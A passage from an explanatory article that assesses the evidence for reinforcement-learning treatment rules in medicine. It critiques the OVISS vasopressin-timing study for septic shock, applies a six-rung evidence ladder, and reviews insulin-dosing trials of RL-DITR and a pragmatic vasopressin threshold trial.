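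The Bottom Line also objects that the study used fitted Q iteration without penalizing treatments that clinicians had never given to similar patients. The rule often differed from clinicians' practice. Among the 2,362 patients who received vasopressin and for whom the rule also recommended it, only 14% received it in the recommended hour.

The rule would give vasopressin to 87% of patients, so much of its apparent benefit could come from starting the drug early in almost everyone. The study compared the rule with three simpler ones, but these start vasopressin late, for example when the norepinephrine dose exceeds 0.7. Murray and colleagues propose fairer comparisons, such as starting vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.25 or six hours after shock begins. If such a rule did equally well, doctors would have little reason to consult individual scores.

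Murray's team also considers the benefit larger than expected from earlier trials. Randomized trials of vasopressin and similar drugs give a risk ratio for death of 0.95 (95% interval 0.87 to 1.04). The difference is smaller than it looks, because the OVISS figure of 0.81 is an odds ratio, which exaggerates a change in risk when deaths are common. With about 41% of patients dying, it corresponds to a risk ratio of about 0.88, near the lower end of the trials' interval. The trials also tested the drug itself, while OVISS tested a rule for when to start it. Natalie Achamallah, an intensive care physician quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, cautions that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

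### The evidence ladder

Zhao arranges the evidence for reinforcement learning in healthcare as a ladder with six rungs. Each rung depends on the ones below it but can't replace them. Here is how OVISS fits:

| Rung | Question | Evidence from OVISS |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Do the states, treatments and rewards fit the clinical decision? | A relevant decision, but a disputed reward |
| Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | Important factors missing and a low E-value |
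| Estimation | Does the policy improve expected outcomes? | Two methods favour the rule |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Similar at other hospitals, but sensitive to the reward and time step |
| Prospective study | Does the system help in practice? | Not tested |
| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last after hospitals adopt it? | Not tested |

For the fifth rung, Zhao recommends starting with simulations and tests at other hospitals, then running a silent trial, in which the system makes recommendations that clinicians don't see. The next steps would be limited use with clinicians and a controlled trial. Researchers should also record when clinicians override the system. After adoption, hospitals need to keep checking outcomes, because the system changes how doctors treat patients and what later records contain.

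Few systems have reached the fifth rung. *From Protocols to Phenotypes* (2026) finds that most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026) advises treating most AI recommendations for sepsis as hypotheses and calls for prospective studies that measure safety before doctors use these recommendations to guide fluids and vasopressors. Zhao notes that researchers more often run randomized studies of systems that choose phone messages or activity suggestions, but those studies frequently measure short-term behaviour instead of health.

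### Trials in patients

Research on insulin dosing is more advanced. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes RL-DITR, a system developed from the records of 12,981 hospital patients. One part of the system predicts how a patient's blood glucose will respond to insulin. The other uses those predictions to plan doses and also learns to stay close to the doses doctors gave.

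On 40 past cases, RL-DITR's doses differed from those of an expert panel by an average of 1.18 units. The average difference was 1.46 units for junior doctors, 1.27 for doctors with intermediate experience and 0.95 for senior doctors. The team then used the system to treat 16 patients, whose average blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L with no severe episodes of low glucose. The trial had no control group, so its results can't separate the system's effect from that of ordinary hospital care.

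Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, ran a randomized trial of a system that appears to be based on RL-DITR. At three hospitals in China, 149 patients with type 2 diabetes received insulin for five days. The system recommended each day's doses for one group, with physicians reviewing them, and senior specialists chose the doses for the other. Patients' glucose was within the target range 76.4% of the time with the system and 73.6% of the time with the specialists. The estimated difference was 2.7 percentage points (95% interval −2.7 to 8.0). The team had decided in advance to call the system non-inferior if the interval excluded a loss of 6 points or more. The system met that standard, but the trial did not show that it was better than the specialists.

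This is good evidence that a dosing system can match specialists on short-term glucose control in such patients. Physicians adopted 752 of the 760 recommendations, so the trial provides little evidence about whether they would catch a dangerous one. The trial also excluded patients with severe heart, liver or kidney disease. It tested the system as a whole, so it doesn't show whether the higher-scoring of two doses was better for a particular patient. Insulin is an easier case than sepsis in one respect, because glucose readings show within hours whether a dose was too high or too low, and doctors can adjust the next one.

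A large trial tests when to add vasopressin, but it does not test the OVISS model. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes the trial, which assigns whole hospitals to one of two strategies and later switches them to the other. Doctors add vasopressin when the total dose of other vasopressors, in norepinephrine equivalents, reaches 0.1 µg/kg/min under one strategy and 0.4 µg/kg/min under the other. They can depart from either strategy when they think a patient needs something different.

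If the lower threshold saves more patients, the result will support starting vasopressin earlier, as the OVISS rule usually does. Showing that the rule picks the right hour for each patient would require a different trial, one that compares the rule with a fixed threshold. FDAAA TrialsTracker's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* lists a start date of February 2024 and a planned completion date of 31 July 2026, with results due by 31 July 2027.
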